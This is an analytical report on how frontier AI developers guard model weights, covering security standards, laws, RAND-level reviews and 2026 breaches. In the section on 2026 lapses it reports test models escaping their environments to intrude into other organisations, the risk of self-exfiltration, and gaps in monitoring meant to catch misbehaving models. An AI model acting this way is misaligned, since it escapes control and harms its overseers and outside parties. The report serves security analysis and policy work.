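Anthropic had recommended two-party control in a July 2023 post, which the 2025 report refers to. So this part of ASL-3 was under way before the Mistral leak, the charges against Ding and the news of OpenAI's forum breach. Anthropic's list of threats also included intruders who might plant surveillance devices in its offices, sixteen months before OpenAI found a recorder behind a television, so that case can't have given Anthropic the idea.

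Security staff made up 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent that its policy had anticipated.

### The attackers ASL-3 leaves out

ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes both state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and roughly ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders and those working for a state, so it differs from RAND's SL3, which does cover an insider with good access.

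The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is broader than it sounds, because Anthropic's definition covers anyone, regardless of skill, who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Ding evaded Google by copying and pasting, but an employee who did the same with access to Claude's weights would count as sophisticated. Anthropic added this exclusion to its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4.

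Anthropic argues that its ASL-3 standard can leave out some groups because the model shouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is reasonable for a government with its own weapons scientists, but it works badly for an insider, who could publish the weights or sell them to the people ASL-3 is supposed to keep out. Two-party control and the limits on outgoing data would still hinder such an employee, so Anthropic had some protection against insiders beyond what the standard required.

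Anthropic narrowed the standard as it applied to trusted employees fourteen months after the charges against Ding became public. If the Google case had prompted these changes, the standard would probably have become stricter on that point.

### What other developers promise

Companies revise their frameworks often, so this table gives the date of each version.

| Company and version | What triggers stronger security | What the company promises |
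|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI itself | At High, layered defences, tight control of access and outside audits; at Critical, no further development until it has worked out what controls are needed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a critical level in one of several fields | Security roughly at RAND's SL2 for weapons and hacking, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it |
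| Meta, February 2025 | Meta judges that a model poses a High or Critical risk | Access only for a core research team, or for a few experts at Critical; protection against theft, at Critical only as far as it is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, August 2025 | No separate trigger for weight security | Enough security to stop a motivated attacker who isn't backed by a state |

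Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to check because it refers to a published scale. Meta promises only what is commercially practicable, so it can decide that a control costs too much for the models it considers most dangerous. xAI's promise is short, but it specifies a kind of attacker, so a theft by an ordinary criminal gang would clearly break it.

None of the four gives an earlier theft as the reason for its security rules. Google does mention its rivals, warning that one developer's security is worth much less to society if the others don't adopt similar measures, since thieves can steal from them instead. The warning is true, but it also gives every company an excuse to wait for the rest.

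### What the law requires

Until 2025, these promises were mostly voluntary in the United States and Europe. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Three newer laws are now the most important.

| Law | Takes effect | Duty to protect weights | When a theft must be reported |
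|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Under the Code, within 5 days of learning of a serious breach, including theft of weights |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Within 15 days, but only if someone is injured or killed as a result |
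| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Within 72 hours, under a definition close to California's |

The EU's AI Act is the strictest law on security, though it requires only "an adequate level" of protection for the most capable models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet that duty. The company has to state which attackers it is defending against, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code also lists measures such as keeping a register of everywhere the weights are stored, checking the backgrounds of people with access, and having external testers check the defences.

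The Code is voluntary, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the EU has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that make them.

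California's SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own security practices, but a developer that doesn't follow the framework it publishes risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must address theft by people inside the company as well as outside it. The law also protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, which might help an employee in Leopold Aschenbrenner's position.

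California's SB 53 requires a company whose weights are stolen to report the theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury. None of the losses since 2023 is known to have caused either, so the law wouldn't have required a report on any of them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered a theft of weights that clearly increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the New York law closer to California's.

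Even when a company must report a theft, it reports to a government office, so its rivals may never learn how the thief got in. California's emergency services office will publish an annual summary starting in 2027, but it will be anonymized.

The laws explain some of the security measures better than others. SB 53 became law in September 2025, after Anthropic had activated ASL-3 and OpenAI had tightened security at its offices. The EU Act was already law when the companies took these steps, and they had seen several drafts of the Code, so they may have prepared early. The laws' effect on company documents is clearer. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on security, as "focused on specific regulatory obligations".

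### Models that can hack

In 2026, the models' hacking ability became a separate reason for tighter security. A stolen model that can break into well-defended networks is more dangerous than one that can only write convincing emails. Thieves can also use such models in their attacks, and developers have to consider that a model might escape its test environment on its own.

In the Gordon-Loeb model, the first two effects raise both the loss from a theft and the chance of one. The invented developer from the earlier table, with a 2 percent risk and a $10 billion loss, would spend $13.1 million on security. If both figures double, the best amount to spend rises to $27.3 million. If better attackers also halve the protection that each dollar buys, it rises to $38 million. The company can reach that conclusion from the results of its own tests, without news of a breach.

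OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that on the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model with this ability could attack well-defended systems without anyone telling it how. OpenAI stopped some internal work with Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights among the new controls, which OpenAI had begun introducing while it developed the model. OpenAI later rated the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical.

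An incident, as well as more capable models, helped to change a policy at OpenAI. On 18 August the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the changes to its safety practices followed both its models' July intrusion at Hugging Face and the finding about Astra. The incident was OpenAI's own, though, and nobody had stolen anything from the company. The intrusion also showed how capable the models had become, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

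Encrypting the weights was also an older idea, since OpenAI had called in May 2024 for chips that would do this. The finding about Astra probably made encryption more urgent.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and "the security guarding its model weights".

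It makes sense to tighten security before training starts. The weights become worth stealing as soon as the model is good, which may be months before the company releases it, and the systems around a model are hard to rebuild while thousands of chips are training it.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. Anthropic had separately paused some releases because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

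Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Ortutay (2026) reported the same in the Associated Press article *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and noted that Anthropic had made its stock market debut on 19 November.

There are two reasons to believe Amodei's denial. Six weeks is a lot of time to lose for a company that, by his account, is rarely more than a few months from its American competitors. And the chief executive of a newly listed company would take a serious legal risk by falsely denying a security incident in public.

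Amodei's denial seems to cover only incidents at Anthropic. He doesn't discuss whether the arrest at OpenAI seven weeks earlier influenced the decision. It might have made Anthropic more nervous, but a recorder in a meeting room isn't a reason to delay a training run, and better protection for the weights wouldn't have stopped it.

In the same essay, Amodei describes a different way one developer could affect another's security. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He gives no example involving security, and the story makes his company look good. If he is right, though, some developers may tighten their security because they fear losing staff to a rival that handles it well.

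### Whether the leaks had an indirect influence

The documents don't mention the leaks, but the leaks may have influenced the people who wrote them. The LLaMA leak gave legislators a concrete example of a risk that had previously worried specialists. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak six weeks before the White House announced its commitments, and asked about some of the issues the commitments covered, such as who could get the weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* mentioned the leak right after Meta's promise to protect its unreleased models.

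The dates fit, but the commitments would probably have included some promise about security anyway. The White House had already met the heads of leading AI companies in early May 2023, before the senators wrote, and ChatGPT's success had made AI a political subject by then. The commitments also cover many other subjects, from watermarks to climate change.

There is better evidence that Meta's leak influenced a rival's written policy and a European legal text indirectly, through RAND. The introduction to RAND's 2024 report cites the irreversible leak of at least one leading model. Google DeepMind later tied its framework to RAND's security levels. A March 2025 draft of the EU's Code of Practice also called for companies to reach at least RAND's SL3 or something equivalent, although the final version leaves out the number.

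RAND's researchers would very likely have written much the same report if Meta's approval process had prevented the LLaMA leak. The report mentions the leak in one sentence, alongside the danger of misuse, the value of the technology and national security. Most of the 38 ways to steal weights in the report had nothing to do with how LLaMA got out.

Indirect influence is hard to establish because almost any later rule could be credited to almost any earlier leak. If the leaks had shaped the rules, the rules would probably address copies of models shared with customers and researchers, since that is how Meta's and Mistral's models leaked. They would also protect internal discussions and chip designs, be strictest about employees with legitimate access, and require companies to warn one another. The frameworks and laws do usually mention insiders, but otherwise they concentrate on the unreleased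 weights of the most powerful models, which no outsider is publicly known to have stolen.

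## How well leading developers protect their models in late 2026

As far as the public knows, no outsider has stolen the unreleased weights of a leading model. That may be because the protection is good, or because the most capable thieves would leave no trace. In December 2026, press reports about outside security reviews gave a rough measure of the protection at two companies.

### The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

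On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other governments. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A company at level 3 should be able to keep out criminal gangs and other groups without state backing, but it can't reliably stop skilled government hackers.

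The press accounts focus on foreign hackers, but SL3 is also the lowest level that covers insiders. A company just below it may therefore still be exposed to an employee like Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied Google's chip files.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That reply is also the best available evidence that RAND did the reviews, but it doesn't show whether RAND saw more at OpenAI. Reuters couldn't verify the Financial Times report and got no immediate answer from either company.

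Anthropic's objection is serious because most of what separates SL3 from SL2, such as two-person approval, is invisible from outside. A reviewer who can't see the company's systems would have to judge such controls from published documents and conversations with staff. The reviewer could rate the company too low if it has controls it never described, or too high if a documented control fails in practice, as Google's transfer monitoring did when Ding pasted documents into his notes.

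It's also unclear how far below SL3 "just below" is, since a company can miss the level because of one weak control or twenty. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the level describes the company, not any particular model. A developer might guard an unreleased model much better than one it runs for customers in many data centres.

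Still, the reported level is plausible. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said this was well below what a company needs to defend itself against a country like China, and that people like her had been warning about it for years. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article about protecting unreleased models, also puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3. These judgements may draw on some of the same information, so they shouldn't be treated as fully independent.

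On 2 December, the same week the report came out, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that recent unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. US authorities added that the threat wasn't immediate or widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the Financial Times article. But some governments already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and stealing such a discovery could help them do so.

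RAND's security level measures only how well companies protect their model weights, not how well they guard a discovery such as a mathematical method for breaking a cipher, which might fill just a few pages.

### What Anthropic conceded in August

According to Faisal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 wasn't good enough. It put two groups "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-day flaws.

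A zero-day flaw is a weakness that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. Attackers often need several. They might use one to get into an employee's browser, another to take over the whole computer and a third to reach the servers beyond it. Finding a new chain of these flaws takes a lot of skill and money, so companies tend to associate it with governments.

These exclusions closely resemble those in ASL-3, the security standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025. Over the next fifteen months, Anthropic went from Opus 4 to far more capable models, but the groups it didn't expect to stop remained much the same.

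The August statement also narrows the dispute with RAND. Both sides agree that Anthropic can't reliably stop a determined state. They may disagree about whether Anthropic fully meets SL3. Its broad exclusion of insiders counts against it, because SL3 is supposed to cover them.

Anthropic added that no developer of leading models, itself included, was secure against the excluded attackers, and that it was investing heavily in becoming so. It is probably right about its rivals, but it can't inspect their internal systems, the same weakness it later found in RAND's assessments.

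The *Risk Report* is mainly about harm that models might do on their own, the automation of AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Its "Model weight security" passage takes up less than a page, in an appendix on how Anthropic monitors its own use of Claude. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Mowshowitz (2026) found it odd that Anthropic had left hacking out of the main threats it assessed.

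Mowshowitz also describes Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in the report. Anthropic intends it only for internal use and considers it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its best model for outside customers at the time. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Anyone who stole Model 2's weights would have a better model than any Anthropic customer could use.

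Stealing a model sold to the public could be nearly as bad as stealing a restricted one. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation because of its hacking ability, while it sold Fable 5 to the general public. The two have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of Anthropic's report. Anthropic runs Fable 5 with more filters that block dangerous requests, but those filters are separate from the weights, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights would in effect have stolen Mythos 5.

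### Lapses that became public in 2026

Several incidents are consistent with the view that these companies are hard to steal from but have weaker security outside their core systems. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the code that lets software use a model. They then used Anthropic's models for things outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the contractors could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

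Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights or customer data and didn't get into the company's core networks. But Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outsider. A tip had also led Google to discover the full extent of Ding's copying, and Google then reacted quickly too.

In October, security testers exploited flaws in other companies' software to get into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its employees use to discuss their work. In *AI #192* (2026), Mowshowitz called this the scariest of that autumn's hacks and noted that OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack. No harm is known to have followed, but the testers reached the same kind of material that a hacker took from OpenAI's internal forum in 2023. That earlier breach had been public for more than two years by then.

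Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of AI has gaps too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's automated checks didn't cover all employees or all activity on its sensitive computing clusters. The checks are meant to catch misbehaving models, but an employee who wanted to misuse a model would also benefit from the gaps.

Three researchers from Hacktron, which CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) called a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in July with at most nine person-days of work in total. RAND's SL2 attacker has at least that much labour available, although the researchers also had AI assistance that would have been hard to buy at any price when RAND defined SL2.

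The researchers reached an account with access to source code, not the systems that hold the weights. A company can protect those systems separately, so this doesn't put OpenAI below SL2. But it does suggest that an attacker could gain much of the access needed to steal the weights for very little money.

A model might also copy its own weights to outside computers without any human thief. Anthropic lists this, called self-exfiltration, among the dangers it assesses. The Claude models that got into three organisations' systems during tests hadn't copied themselves, and Anthropic had deliberately turned off their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a configuration error in another company's test environment. But Anthropic noticed the intrusions only after OpenAI had announced a similar incident.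 Mowshowitz therefore doubts that the company would notice something worse, and he is not convinced that it can reliably prevent self-exfiltration by future models.

### What is known about other developers

The accounts of the December reviews give levels only for OpenAI and Anthropic. This table compares each leading developer's promises with any known findings by an outside assessor.

| Developer | Its own standard or promise | Assessed RAND level | Assessor | Date |
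|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stronger controls for models with High or Critical abilities | At or just below SL3 | Probably RAND | Reported 4 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | ASL-3, its own standard | At or just below SL3 | RAND, according to Anthropic | Reported 4 December 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's abilities | None known | None known | None known |
| Meta | Protection against theft; for Critical models, only as far as is practicable | None known | None known | None known |
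| xAI | Enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing | None known | None known | None known |
| Mistral | Adequate protection under the EU's Code of Practice | None known | None known | None known |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu | A general promise by Zhipu, in 2024, to invest in cybersecurity | None known | None known | None known |

The lack of an outside assessment is most frustrating at Google DeepMind, because it is the only company in the table that ties its promises to RAND's levels. An assessment would directly test whether it keeps them. Google also has far more experience than the younger companies in running secure data centres, but it still failed to stop Ding. An assessor would need to check the systems that hold Google's best models before giving it credit for its security elsewhere.

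Google has promised SL4 only for models that could automate AI research. By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic might have about the right protection at SL3 for their present models, with little or no margin. Dario Amodei has warned about progress towards AI that improves itself without human oversight. If he is right, SL3 will soon be too low by Google's standard.

The empty cells matter less for the Chinese companies because all four have published the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. They still have training methods and unreleased models to protect, and there is no public basis for comparing how well they protect them.

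General safety scorecards don't fill these gaps. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. A panel of experts gives companies letter grades on subjects as different as governance, risk assessment and present-day harms. A company could earn a decent grade for its published policies while leaving its weights poorly guarded, so the grade can't be converted into a RAND level.

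An older account is from June 2024, when The Washington Times (2024) described security at some of the top laboratories as "pitiful". It was reporting on a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, whose researchers had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. The description is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show which companies were better or worse.

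### What the levels can show about earlier incidents

The December reviews do not show whether the leaks and thefts since 2023 changed companies' security, because nobody knows what level the companies would have received before the incidents. RAND published the scale in 2024, more than a year after LLaMA leaked. A company that reached SL3 in 2026 might have started at SL1 and improved a great deal, or it might have been close to SL3 all along.

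Attackers have also improved. Suppose, for illustration, that AI tools let a criminal group do ten times as much with the same money as it could in 2024. A $1 million attack, the most that SL3 is meant to stop, would then be as powerful as a $10 million one used to be. A company would have to strengthen its defences considerably just to stay at SL3. (Money isn't the whole difference, since a state can also draw on its intelligence agencies and its power over people within its borders.)

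The meaning of the result also depends on the reviewers' method, which the accounts of the December reviews don't explain. An unchanged level would mean real improvement if the reviewers asked which attackers the company could stop today. If they instead compared the company's controls with the list that RAND drew up in 2024, the same level could mean that the company hadn't improved its security and had become easier to steal from.

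The reviews show that any security improvements the incidents prompted were limited. After three and a half years of leaks, thefts and alleged spying, neither company had reached the level at which RAND would expect it to withstand even the standard operations of a leading state agency.

### Why developers stop short of levels 4 and 5

Companies and their critics broadly agree on what higher security would involve. Rosen said developers would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). They disagree about whether these measures are worth the burden and who should bear it.

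Cost is probably the weakest excuse for not reaching SL4. If SL4 required, say, 100 more security staff at $1 million a year each, they would cost $100 million a year. That is about 4 percent of the revenue from Anthropic's programming assistant alone, which was running at about $2.5 billion a year in the spring of 2026. New hardware and rebuilt data centres would add a lot to the cost, but these companies already spend billions on computing.

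Anne Neuberger, who has served as a US deputy national security adviser and the NSA's head of intelligence operations, thinks the laboratories spend too little on protecting their technology given how dangerous they say it is. They "should frankly be required to do a lot more", she told the Financial Times. This fits the Gordon-Loeb model, in which a company that counts only its own losses spends much less on security than the public would want. A legal requirement would remove the advantage that careless competitors now have.

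The delay to research is a better argument. Researchers on an isolated network can't freely install new software or use ordinary online services, and they may have to wait for a colleague's approval before accessing a model. A model on sale is even harder to isolate, because its weights have to be on machines that answer millions of requests from the internet. Complete isolation would be more practical for a model like Model 2, which has no outside customers, though it would still slow the company's own researchers every day.

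A rough calculation shows how much SL4 would have to reduce the risk of theft to justify slower research. Suppose it slowed a developer's research by 10 percent, leaving the developer about five weeks behind where it would otherwise be after a year. Suppose also that the developer led its foreign rivals by 26 weeks and that a theft of its weights would wipe out the whole lead. Considering only the developer's lead, SL4 would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than about 20 percentage points. If the slowdown were only 2 percent, a cut of about 4 points would be enough.

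All of those numbers are invented, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a good estimate of the chance of theft. But the example illustrates why sensible people can disagree. Someone who thinks China will probably steal the weights within a few years should want SL4 now, even if they care only about the race. Others may think the risk is small, or that a determined state would defeat SL4 anyway, and they will expect SL4 mostly to cause delay. The calculation leaves out the harm that stolen models could do to everyone else, which makes the case for security stronger.

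Companies can also reasonably argue that they need government help. A private security team doesn't know which foreign units are targeting it or what tools they have. Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies. RAND judged in 2024 that companies probably couldn't reach SL5 without help from national security agencies.

That argument is much stronger for SL5 than for the levels below it. A company doesn't need classified information to ban phones near the weights, install hardware that limits outgoing data or cut the number of employees with access. It certainly doesn't need such information to finish the work at SL3. Even for SL5, developers now have a draft standard to work from.

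In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team argued that the problem was solvable but would take some work. Anthropic takes a similar position in public. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security first among the areas where it needs to "quickly and dramatically improve", and its six-week delay to training in November 2026 suggests that it will give up some speed for that. Six weeks is slightly more time than the company would lose in a year from the 10 percent slowdown in the example. But Anthropic chose a one-time delay, while the controls at SL4 would slow its researchers every week.
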